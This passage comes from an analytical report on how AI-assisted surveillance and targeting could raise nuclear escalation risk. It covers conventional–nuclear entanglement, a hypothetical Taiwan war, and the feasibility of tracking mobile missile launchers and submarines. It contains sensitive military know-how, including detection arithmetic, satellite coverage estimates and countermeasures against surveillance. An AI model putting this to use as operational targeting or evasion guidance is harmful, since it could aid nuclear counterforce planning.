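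Aircraft pose the same problem. Arbatov and his co-authors point out that Russia might send some bombers on conventional missions while others patrolled with nuclear weapons to avoid being attacked on the ground. A NATO fighter pilot who met a bomber could not tell which mission it was on.

Governments could reduce this risk by giving up dual-capable missiles or making the nuclear and conventional versions easy to tell apart. According to the Carnegie Endowment's report, they are highly unlikely to cut back on these missiles, partly because some may believe that an enemy's uncertainty about which missiles are nuclear helps deter it.

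### Talmadge on a war between China and the United States

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has applied Posen's theory to China most fully. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), she asks whether a conventional war with the United States could lead China to use nuclear weapons even if Washington did not intend to attack its nuclear arsenal. Part of her answer is the physical threat, since American conventional attacks on missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems, all normal targets in such a war, could do real damage to China's ability to retaliate.

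The other part is that Chinese leaders already at war with the United States would tend to interpret the damage pessimistically. They might suspect that the Americans were trying to destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or weakening them before a nuclear attack. Talmadge considers such fears reasonable. China might then decide that a limited nuclear strike was its least bad option, despite its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Such a strike might aim to gain a military advantage or to coerce the United States into stopping.

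The risk depends largely on how the United States would fight. Its method relies on early, heavy attacks on an opponent's defences and command network. Talmadge says in *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, an essay version of the study published in Majalla, that the Pentagon developed this method against Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Serbia, none of which had nuclear weapons. Used against China, it would strike much of what also protects China's nuclear missiles.

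Talmadge (2018) describes the risk of nuclear war as low in absolute terms but higher than most policymakers and analysts believe. Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, replied in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that she was wrong to assume an immediate full-scale assault. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, a later article in the journal that published her study, rates the risk as extremely low. If Washington began with a limited campaign around Taiwan, China would lose fewer nuclear assets and both governments would have more time to notice what was happening.

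### A war over Taiwan, step by step

Posen's and Talmadge's arguments do not depend on AI, but AI could change how fast a conventional war wears down nuclear forces. A war over Taiwan is a useful example because Open Nuclear Network (2026) judges that a crisis there would do more to change calculations about nuclear deployments in the region than one in Korea or the South China Sea. In the hypothetical war below, which shows where AI could make a difference, China has attacked Taiwan and is firing DF-26s at American ships and at air bases on Guam. The US president has ordered the military to stop the missiles and does not intend to attack China's nuclear forces.

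Suppose American analysts are searching satellite and drone images for China's DF-26 missile launchers. Without AI they find five a day, and the military destroys every one. After three days China has lost 15 launchers, about five of which have a nuclear role. If software lets the analysts find 20 a day, China loses 60 in the same period, including about 20 with a nuclear role, a fifth of its nuclear DF-26 launchers. The military's orders are the same in both cases. It is uncertain whether AI could find launchers at that rate, and China would try hard to prevent it.

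The same technology could help American forces to spare nuclear launchers by distinguishing them from conventional ones. Suppose software labels launchers as nuclear or conventional correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the commander attacks only those labelled conventional. About 5 per cent of those would still have a nuclear role. In 60 strikes, about three nuclear launchers would be destroyed, down from 20 without the software, but the chance of hitting at least one would still be about 96 per cent. With 99 per cent accuracy, that chance falls to about 26 per cent.

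Both accuracy figures are invented, and the DF-26 is a hard case for this kind of software. A model might learn to recognise the guards, vehicles or routines that go with nuclear units, but a brigade that handles both nuclear and conventional warheads may have no distinctive habits. China could also disguise one kind as the other, which would make the software repeat the same mistake.

A missile launcher drives away soon after firing. If it stays for an hour and analysts need 40 minutes to find it, the commander has 20 minutes to check the target and hit it. If AI finds it in ten minutes, the commander has 50, and could spend the extra half hour making sure that the missile is conventional. But a commander whose ships have been hit is more likely to fire at once, before the launcher can shoot again, so the military has to decide in advance to use the extra time for checking. Zhao and Li cite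 American generals who expect AI, automated weapons and hypersonic missiles to make future wars "extremely lethal and fast".

American aircraft need a way through China's air defences, so the United States also attacks radars and communications. These radars protect nuclear as well as conventional forces. AI could help planners work out which links in the network matter most. Unless planners exclude them, the program may well pick links that both forces share, since many units depend on those. The same analysis could produce a list of links to avoid, provided that American intelligence knows which ones the nuclear forces use. At sea, American submarines and underwater drones are hunting Chinese attack submarines close to where China's missile submarines operate.

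**China strikes back at satellites.** China attacks early-warning satellites to get more missiles past American and Japanese defences. AI makes little difference to this step, because China can already locate the satellites from their predictable orbits. But AI could affect how Washington interprets the attack. An analyst who had considered the conventional explanation in advance, or a program designed to include it, could help officials see that the attack fits China's missile campaign. A program trained to treat the loss of satellites as a sign of nuclear attack would instead encourage them to expect one.

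Chinese leaders learn that within days they have lost nuclear-role launchers, radars and some communications. They can still retaliate against the American mainland, because DF-26s cannot reach it and the silo-based and longer-range mobile missiles that can are untouched. But they would fear that those longer-range missiles are next. They do not know what information the American software has, so they cannot tell whether the United States hit nuclear launchers by mistake or deliberately. The more capable they believe American AI to be, the less plausible a mistake will seem to them.

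China sends its long-range mobile missiles out of their bases and hides them. American surveillance, again with AI's help, detects the movement within hours. Officials in Washington now face all of Acton's problems at once. The dispersal could be a precaution or the start of a nuclear attack, the satellites that would warn of an attack are damaged, and the mobile missiles become harder to find each hour. Attacking the missiles would confirm Beijing's fears. The crisis may ease if Washington holds back and explains what the strikes on the DF-26s were for, but only if the message gets through and Chinese leaders believe it.

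Such a war could also lead to nuclear use without entanglement. CSIS ran a series of Taiwan war games and reported the results in December 2024 (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2024). The main danger was that China's leaders, facing defeat and perhaps the end of Communist Party rule, would deliberately use nuclear weapons to rescue a failing invasion. Three of the games ended in nuclear catastrophe. AI could increase this danger simply by helping American forces win faster, even if they never struck a nuclear launcher. Better identification of warheads would not reduce it. The study treats diplomacy that offers China a way to stop without humiliation as more promising.

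### Russian and Chinese views

The contributors to the Carnegie volume by Acton and colleagues share much of this analysis. Arbatov and his co-authors believe that even a local conflict could escalate quickly to nuclear war, and say that only luck prevented a catastrophe in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In a later paper, *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) call a war between nuclear-armed great powers unlikely but not unimaginable, and say that the risk of nuclear war is growing.

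Analysts disagree about how likely some of the triggering events are. Acton argues that China and Russia would have strong incentives to attack American early-warning systems in a conventional war, and his two newer mechanisms rest largely on that claim. The Russian authors expect both sides to leave early-warning satellites alone, because each understands what an attack would mean, but they admit that Russian strategy is too unclear for anyone to be sure. Most of the Chinese experts Zhao and Li interviewed, especially those with technical backgrounds, doubted that anti-satellite weapons would bring a decisive advantage. Zhao and Li conclude that the United States probably overestimates China's willingness to use such weapons.

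If they are right, misinterpreted warning is less likely to start in the way Acton describes. The danger remains because American officials who expect such attacks might see Chinese anti-satellite units moving and strike those units first. In addition, the evidence for Chinese restraint comes from interviews before 2017 with experts who would not be giving the orders.

Zhao and Li also have more confidence in China's leaders than many foreign analysts do. A small group at the top, probably the Politburo Standing Committee or the Central Military Commission, would decide collectively whether to use nuclear weapons. Officers below them tend to avoid risks when they lack clear instructions. Most Chinese experts also have complete faith in their country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Acton accepts that the promise reduces some risks, and thinks it extremely unlikely that China would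 use nuclear weapons against the conventional forces threatening its deterrent. His view of what Beijing would do is therefore closer to Zhao and Li's than to Talmadge's. He also stresses Zhao and Li's point that the promise is less useful when Washington does not believe it. American officials might mistake an attack on a satellite for preparation for a nuclear strike, an error that Chinese officials may assume nobody could make.

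The two countries also disagree about who should fix the problem. American officials blame China's reported plans to attack satellites. Many Chinese experts blame the American policy of being ready to launch missiles under attack, which makes the loss of warning so alarming. There is a similar dispute over the THAAD missile-defence system that the United States placed in South Korea. Washington says the system is for use against North Korea, but Chinese experts fear its radar could help track China's nuclear missiles. A retired Chinese general and a retired Chinese admiral have said China should be ready to attack the system in a war with the United States. Zhao and Li expect Beijing would regard such a strike as a justified defence of its deterrent, while Washington and Seoul would see it as an extreme provocation because they don't believe the radar threatens China.

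Chinese and American experts disagree about what would happen after the first nuclear explosion. Researchers spoke to 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community, most of whom thought a war with the United States was very unlikely to turn nuclear (The World, 2019). They believed that a limited nuclear war was practically impossible, because both sides would rush to escalate before they lost their weapons, and that this prospect would deter either side from starting one. The resulting article, *Dangerous Confidence?*, notes that Americans worry more about inadvertent escalation but are more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. An American president might therefore order a small nuclear strike as a warning, expecting Beijing to stop, but Beijing might take it as the start of an unlimited war.

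## Can AI-assisted surveillance track mobile missile launchers?

The Taiwan example assumed that software might let American forces find 20 missile launchers a day instead of five. Analysts disagree about whether such an increase is possible. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, warns that new sensors and big-data analysis may expose mobile missiles so much that their owners can no longer be sure of being able to retaliate. Other researchers, who have modelled the search in detail, think a competent crew can still hide. Much of the dispute is about how often a sensor can observe a launcher and what the crew does in between.

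### From a satellite image to a target

An attacker has to complete four steps to destroy a launcher. It must detect a possible target, such as a bright spot on a radar image of a forest clearing. It must identify the object as a missile launcher and not a fuel tanker or a crane. It must track the launcher's position as it moves. Finally, it must target the launcher by getting a weapon to the right place before the vehicle leaves. An attacker that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each step completes all four against about 66 launchers in 100.

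Most mobile missile launchers are easy to track in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile intercontinental missiles in garrisons at known locations, as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), an essay arguing that AI could make a disarming strike practical in the 2030s. Tracking becomes hard when the launchers disperse, as they probably would in a crisis. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so nobody knows how well a whole force would hide or how well an intelligence agency would search for it.

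### What each sensor contributes

Optical satellites take the clearest pictures, and they have become much cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares the French SPOT satellites, first launched in 1986, with the SkySats that the American company Planet operates. The SPOT satellites cost $200 million to build and had a resolution of 10 metres, while the SkySats cost less than $5 million each and have a resolution of half a metre. Planet has 21 SkySats, which together can photograph a given place about six times a day. It also has more than 150 smaller satellites that cover the whole Earth daily at a resolution of 4 metres, at which a launcher is only a few pixels long.

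Cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they get for about 30 per cent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States. All four were visible at once for only 64 of 8,760 hours. A government planning a surprise attack could wait for such an hour, as Pimpale suggests, but an air force already at war has to search in whatever weather it gets.

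Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its path to produce an image of the ground as detailed as one from a much larger antenna. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight change in frequency that their motion adds to the echo. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger change, but new algorithms have allowed Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite to detect cars moving at only 8 kilometres per hour. Once a launcher parks, moving-target radar can no longer detect it, and it has to be picked out from everything else that is standing still. Radar satellites also look sideways, so mountains cast shadows that can hide a road. Pimpale notes that many Russian and Chinese patrol routes run through mountains for this reason.

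Unlike satellites in low orbit, drones can stay over an area for hours. They cannot fly over Russia or China in peacetime, and air defences can shoot them down in a war. But the kind of conventional campaign that worries Posen and Talmadge would weaken those defences, and the attacker could then send drones to watch the roads that launchers use. Pimpale estimates that covering the likely areas would take dozens of drones.

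Satellites can also intercept radio signals. When several satellites receive the same transmission, analysts can calculate where it came from, even if the transmitter is under a camouflage net. Crews can respond by using landlines, sending very short bursts, or staying off the radio, since they can receive an order without transmitting.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute predicts that advances in tracking mobile launchers will come from combining satellites and drones with phone tracking, hacked security cameras and informants, rather than from any single sensor. It expects that AI will be needed to decide where to direct these sources and to identify targets in the data they collect.

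### How far a launcher can go between looks

A launcher driving at 60 kilometres per hour can travel 10 kilometres in ten minutes. If nobody is watching and it can go in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the circle covers about 2,830 square kilometres, so a surveillance gap three times as long leaves nine times the area to search. Roads make the search easier, because a launcher that had to stay on a single road could be anywhere along 20 kilometres of it after ten minutes, or 60 kilometres after 30. Real road networks fall between these two cases.

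| Time unobserved | Area if the launcher can go anywhere | Length of a single road | Example of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 314 km² | 20 km | A much denser radar constellation than today's |
| 30 minutes | 2,830 km² | 60 km | Current radar satellites, according to Pimpale |
| 48 minutes | 7,240 km² | 96 km | Planet's planned 30 daily passes, in Fetter and Sankaran |
| 4 hours | 181,000 km² | 480 km | The six daily SkySat passes |

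These figures assume evenly spaced passes and a crew that never stops driving. If the crew spent the four hours parked in a shed, the launcher would not have moved, but the attacker would not know that.

A mobile launcher can also move while a weapon is in flight towards it. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of a long-range ballistic missile at 20 to 40 minutes, and a cruise missile could take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. American warheads cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. The United States has also chosen not to build nuclear missiles that can be retargeted in flight, because an opponent might interfere with the retargeting message.

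An attacker using these missiles would have to fire a barrage that covered everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes up to a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher must stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or drive across country. Attacking 100 launchers would therefore take up to 1,200 warheads in the first case and, at three dozen per launcher, 3,600 in the second. The United States has roughly 1,800 deployed.

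A conventional attacker avoids this problem if it has an armed aircraft or drone close to the launcher, since the weapon can then arrive within minutes or seconds. The best-known attempt to hunt launchers this way came during the Gulf War. In January 1991, Iraq began firing conventional Scud missiles at Israel from mobile launchers in its western desert, hoping to draw Israel into the war and break up the coalition against Iraq. The coalition diverted hundreds of strike sorties to find and attack the launchers, an effort Breaking Defense describes as "largely fruitless".

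The coalition had advantages that a country hunting nuclear launchers might lack. Its aircraft could fly over Iraq, and every Scud launch revealed where a launcher had just been. A nuclear launcher would reveal its position this way only after it had fired. But the coalition lacked today's small radar satellites and software to search their images. The Scud hunt is therefore good evidence that detecting a launcher is not enough if it can drive away, but weak evidence about how long a crew could stay hidden now.

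### Telling launchers from trucks

Machine learning is most useful for sorting images. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. A later American research effort trained software to look for signs that North Korea or another adversary was preparing to launch a nuclear missile. Software can also combine a faint radar return with an intercepted signal, or use roads, slopes and past habits to rank the likely locations of a missing launcher.

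Searches for mobile launchers can produce many false alarms because trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 similar vehicles. A program that detects 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles produces 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent instead, the false alarms fall to about 100 and roughly half of all alarms are real, but it still misses five launchers.

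Fetter and Sankaran give a more pessimistic example, in which an error rate of only 0.01 per cent produces about 100 false targets for each real one. That result requires about a million other vehicles for every launcher. If there were only a thousand per launcher, as assumed above, about 90 per cent of the identified targets would be real at the same error rate. How useful the software is therefore depends heavily on how much the attacker can narrow the search before using it.

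Frequent observation narrows the search. If the 100,000 vehicles are spread evenly over a million square kilometres and a satellite loses sight of a single launcher for ten minutes, the circle the launcher could have reached contains about 31 similar vehicles. Software with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 0.3 of them on average, so an alarm would have about a 75 per cent chance of being the launcher. After 30 minutes, the circle contains about 280 similar vehicles and the chance drops to about 25 per cent. Software that is nearly useless for searching a whole country could therefore be quite good at finding a launcher again after a short gap.

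A second sensor also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of launchers and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, both would flag the same ordinary truck only once in 10,000 times. About 90 per cent of their shared alarms would be real, but requiring both sensors to agree would mean missing about ten launchers instead of five. A good disguise removes much of this benefit because it can cause both sensors to misidentify the same vehicle.

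All these calculations assume that the attacker knows its error rates. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognise a missile from images taken at a slant. When testers gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved since journalists reported that test in 2021, but an attacker's error rates would still be hard to know, because Russia and China may never show their full range of camouflage and decoys in peacetime, and the attacker cannot test its software on tricks it has not seen.

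A long conventional war could provide the missing practice. In the 1991 Gulf War, America's Patriot missile-defence system failed at first because Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and the debris confused it. Engineers made 11 changes to the software before the system worked. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that there would be time for such corrections before a nuclear war, but accept that they may be possible in a long conventional one. Weeks spent hunting dual-capable missiles such as the DF-26 would give American analysts many images of China's attempts to hide its launchers, and some of those images would help them find the longer-range nuclear ones.

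Better software can extract more information from a satellite's signal, as new algorithms did for RADARSAT-2, but it cannot recover what the sensor never recorded. If a launcher was under a roof, behind a mountain or out of range when the satellite passed, AI can estimate where it went but cannot show that it is there.

### What constant radar coverage would cost

Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek* (2021), estimated what an attacker would need. MacDonald, now at the Carnegie Endowment, designed constellations of radar satellites and ran repeated random simulations to see how often they would detect a launcher. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about its position would grow and how an attack could cover the resulting area, using both a major nuclear power and a weaker one as targets. He found that tracking launchers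 would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total.

Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile missiles. The system would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. At a resolution of one metre, it could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. Congress had cancelled an earlier military programme because of such costs.

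Commercial radar satellites are now far cheaper. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18, each weighing 85 kilograms and costing $5 million to $10 million. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each one can survey about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. Matching the 21 satellites in that study would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, costing $10 billion to $21 billion. Launching each one would add less than $130,000 at $1,500 per kilogram, the price they give for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket.

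A constellation of thousands of satellites is no longer implausible. SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communications satellites in April 2024, and China launched more than 400 satellites of all kinds in about two years. But the comparison overstates the case for small radars, because it considers only their transmitter power and antenna size and leaves out replacements and the computers needed to process the data. Small antennas are also worse at detecting slow vehicles.

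Pimpale argues that a satellite constellation able to follow trucks continuously across a whole country could be built today without any advantage in AI. The United States is developing moving-target satellites to replace its old radar aircraft, and Pimpale reports that the first launches are planned for 2028. The number of satellites is secret, but persistent coverage is a stated goal. If the price of such constellations keeps falling, MacDonald's cost estimate will become a weak reason to think launchers are safe. His other main finding, that cheap countermeasures can defeat the satellites, does not depend on the price.

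### Countermeasures and the attacker's answers

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a later paper presented at Stanford University, MacDonald (2023) argues that other scholars have underestimated launchers because they implicitly assume that crews operate them badly. He concludes that simple changes in crew behavior can protect launchers today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could protect them into the near future.

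The simplest change is to move only when no satellite is overhead. Orbits are predictable, so a crew can wait in a shelter during each pass and drive to another afterwards. With 30 minutes between passes, a launcher moving at 60 kilometres per hour needs a shelter at least every 30 kilometres, or ten for a 300-kilometre route. If the attacker adds satellites until the gap is five minutes, the same route needs 60 shelters. The method fails under continuous coverage, because the attacker can see which shelter the launcher enters. Pimpale adds that an attacker could launch cheap dummy satellites that look like radars, so crews would have to hide from those too.

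Crews can also hide the road under a tunnel of fine metal mesh, which blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Ukraine has used mesh tunnels against drones, so they are practical to build in large numbers. Optical satellites can see through the mesh on a clear day, but the defender can block their view by adding opaque fabric. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could then use satellites with lasers that detect exhaust gas leaking through the cover. Similar satellites already measure methane from industrial sites, but nobody has shown that one could pick out a single truck.

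Mesh would also block phone and navigation signals, so governments would probably avoid covering civilian roads. They might instead cover a few hundred miles of closed military roads. This would hide each launcher's exact position, but an attacker would know that the whole force was somewhere on those roads. Pimpale compares this arrangement to the shelter networks the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned as too expensive.

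The defender can also jam the radar with a transmitter on the ground, which can mask the radar's echoes with noise or, if its operators know enough about the receiver, send back false echoes. But jamming reveals the transmitter's location, and an attacker might search the area around it with other sensors. The defender would therefore also have to jam places where it had no launchers.

Decoys make real launchers harder to identify. Dummy launchers that behave like real ones require money and crews, however, and the attacker can study which vehicles have guards or return to nuclear bases. Fetter and Sankaran think it may be more effective to make real launchers look like ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a small intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle disguised as a common articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite photographs, an attacker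 could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. The attacker's best response would be to follow each lorry from the moment it left a missile base, which again requires coverage without gaps. Defenders can also imitate radio traffic, and Fetter and Sankaran suggest using hundreds of AI-generated decoy transmissions for every real one.

It may also be possible to trick the software. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Changes that fool one program often fool others, so a defender would not need a copy of the attacker's software to develop them. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed methods of protecting neural networks from such changes. Most of these experiments altered digital images, although some altered real objects such as road signs. It would be harder to make a pattern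 that works on a launcher, which satellites photograph from different angles and in changing light. Fetter and Sankaran note that neither side has found a method that always works.

Pimpale accepts that a defender could adopt most of these countermeasures within months, while even an AI-assisted attacker would need a year or more to launch new satellites. The essay's case for the attacker therefore depends on secrecy. If one state built its surveillance system covertly, perhaps by adding radar to communications satellites, it might have a brief opportunity before the other side started hiding its launchers properly. Russia and China have long worried about American surveillance, so they are unlikely to wait for proof of such a system before practising countermeasures.

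### The case for the attacker

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technological advances are undermining states' ability to hide and protect nuclear weapons. Lieber attributes the decline of concealment to "a revolution in remote sensing" in his summary of the paper for the American Physical Society. MacDonald does not dispute that sensors are improving, but he gives launcher crews more credit for adapting to them.

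Long and Green (2015) also challenge the sceptics in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, showing that outside experts have underestimated American intelligence before. In the 1950s, most strategists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, thought Soviet secrecy made it impossible to locate the bases that an American attack would need to hit, but American intelligence had interviewed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union and built detailed maps of military sites. From 1960, satellites photographed the whole country. Long and Green argue that experts are now making a similar mistake about mobile missiles, and that the United States has tracked them more successfully than most analysts believe, notably by intercepting signals.

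This is a good reason to doubt any firm conclusion based on public information, including MacDonald's. He could not model secret sensors or secret countermeasures. The Soviet bases are a less persuasive guide to mobile launchers, since an air base cannot move once it is found. Long and Green also take no position on whether a US disarming strike could have succeeded at any particular time.

The difficulty of tracking launchers also depends on the size of the country and its arsenal. North Korea has less territory in which to hide launchers than Russia or China, so an attacker needs fewer sensors to cover it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute warns that Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to appreciate the threat that better tracking poses to their small forces.

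Losing even some launchers could alarm their owner, so the entanglement argument does not depend on an attacker being able to track them all. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable opponent should be able to counter persistent surveillance, but they are unsure whether governments will consider those countermeasures sufficient or will also build more nuclear weapons.

They also identify a danger that arises before launchers leave their garrisons. If satellites detect crews preparing to leave, an attacker that believes war is imminent may want to strike while it still knows where the launchers are. Because the garrisons' locations are known, the attacker would not need to track launchers continuously, and a few clear images a day might be enough.

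## Can AI-assisted surveillance track missile submarines?

Satellites can photograph missile submarines until they dive. Submerged submarines are much harder to find because seawater absorbs radar waves almost at the surface, and light fades within a few hundred metres even in the clearest ocean. Sound travels much further, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by listening for them. Stupples argues in the UK Defence Journal that AI and networks of sensors are now changing the contest between submarines and the navies hunting them.

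### Why sound matters most

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It makes no sound, so the hunter can stay hidden, but it usually gives only the direction of the noise. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, which also gives the distance. But a submarine can generally hear the pulse from much further away than the sender can detect the echo, so it has time to turn away.

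*Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), by Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution, whose forecast Winter-Levy cited, is the most detailed recent assessment. It reproduces Chinese naval estimates of how far away American sonar could detect a submarine in the Miyako Strait, a gap about 250 kilometres wide in Japan's southern islands. Sonar towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49 kilometres. A large seabed array would detect the slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres.

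The estimates vary so much because temperature, depth, the seabed and background noise all affect how far sound carries. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In shallow water, such variations can change the range of passive sonar more than decades of work to make submarines quieter have.

### What other sensors and AI could add

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft or underwater drone can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. Some claim that new quantum sensors could detect a missile submarine at six kilometres. Because the signal weakens with the cube of the distance, that would take roughly 216 times the sensitivity needed at one kilometre.

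Radar satellites cannot detect a submerged submarine directly, but they can sometimes detect the disturbance its wake causes at the surface. This works best when the submarine is fast and shallow, but missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep. Lasers can penetrate the upper layers of the sea, but a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times. Clouds would also block the laser, and any other object of that size would produce a false contact.

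AI might combine these weak signals. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes how swarms of drones could use data from magnetic sensors, sonar and other sources to find missile submarines and follow them on patrol. However, a magnetic sensor with a range of one kilometre is better for confirming a sonar contact than for searching an ocean.

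Stefanick explains that if false alarms are too dense, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power, because it links unrelated contacts into tracks of submarines that do not exist. With enough training data, neural networks can classify underwater sounds better than older methods, but in published tests their accuracy still falls as the signal becomes fainter relative to the noise.

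Sanchez reached a similar conclusion in a later study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, which examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement in detection, and that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are survivable today. His conclusion does not cover submarines that are already vulnerable, which may include noisier boats.

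### Finding a submarine once and following it

If a hunter detects a submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres per hour) and then loses contact, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square nautical miles after an hour, and about 45,000 after a day. The table shows how many sensors would cover each circle, assuming a range of 10 kilometres for sonar and one kilometre for magnetic sensors. It simply divides the circle's area by the area one sensor covers, so the real numbers would be higher.

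| Time since contact | Area the submarine could be in | Sonars needed | Magnetic sensors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 79 square nautical miles | 1 | 86 |
| 4 hours | 1,260 square nautical miles | 14 | 1,370 |
| 1 day | 45,200 square nautical miles | 490 | 49,400 |

Missile submarines depend for their safety on being hard to detect, since they are no faster than mobile launchers. After four hours at 60 kilometres per hour, a launcher could be anywhere in an area about 42 times as large as a submarine could cover in the same time at 5 knots. If satellites could detect submerged submarines as well as they photograph lorries, submarines might be easier to follow than launchers.

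Instead of searching for a missile submarine repeatedly, a navy can follow close behind it. American attack submarines, nuclear-powered boats built to hunt ships and other submarines, did this to Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. They were so much quieter that they could follow a Soviet boat without its crew noticing. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans "could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

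Shadowing Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War took a large fleet. Zhao (2018), in *Tides of Change*, a Carnegie study of China's missile submarines, reports that the United States had about 100 attack submarines in the 1980s to follow the 6 to 12 missile submarines that the Soviet Union kept at sea. American experts estimate that following each one takes five attack submarines, allowing for travel, training and maintenance, and even five are enough only if the pursuing submarine picks up its target near port. Soviet boats became quieter in the late 1980s, and Zhao quotes the submarine specialist Owen Cote as saying that the whole US Navy sometimes had to deploy to find one of them. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the acoustic advantage it had before then, against either Russia or China.

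Underwater drones are cheaper than attack submarines, but they run out of energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power source that could travel 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots, enough to follow the submarine in the example for about 12 days. If the submarine doubled its speed, the drone would run out of energy in about 30 hours. Diesel engines would take a drone further but make it easier to hear, and a drone with a quiet nuclear reactor would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

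Drones could follow a submarine in relays, each calling for a replacement before its energy ran out. Stefanick assumes they can signal to each other over 10 kilometres, though even that range would take a loud transmitter. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. This estimate may be too high, since a much sparser network could work if drones surfaced and radioed for replacements days in advance. But a drone might lose the submarine while surfacing to transmit, and its radio signal could reveal the pursuit.

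### Why Stefanick expects submarines to stay hidden

Stefanick supports his 20-year forecast with a hypothetical search whose assumptions favour the hunter. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of China's or Russia's likely patrol areas, and ten American attack submarines look for them. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres per hour, detects every missile submarine within 10 kilometres and has no false alarms. The Americans also know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in.

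The search would take 63 days if the submarines stayed still. Because they can move into waters already searched, it takes about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular one. The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. America's own missile submarines patrol an area at least ten times as large and are harder to hear.

The defender can also search for the attack submarines hunting its missile submarines. If its seabed sensors find attack submarines at three times the rate at which those submarines find missile submarines, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of making the first detection. It can use loud active sonar in its own waters, with silent receivers placed away from the transmitter, so that an intruder hears the pulse but does not know where the receivers are. A missile submarine can lead a possible follower past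 these sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing.

Other countermeasures waste the hunter's time or put it in danger. A decoy can play a recording of a real submarine, and shallow water filters out some of the high frequencies that would distinguish the recording from the real thing. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres, although its performance is hard to verify. Defenders can also jam sonar and lay remote-controlled mines near their ports. AI may help defenders more than hunters, because fixed sensors in home waters can record continuously and provide data for training software.

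These defences depend on the defender keeping control of the sea and sky near its coast. The conventional campaign that Talmadge describes would attack the radars, air defences and communications they rely on. Stefanick's forecast is therefore more likely to hold for American submarines, which need little protection, than for Chinese or Russian ones during a major war.

### The case for transparent oceans

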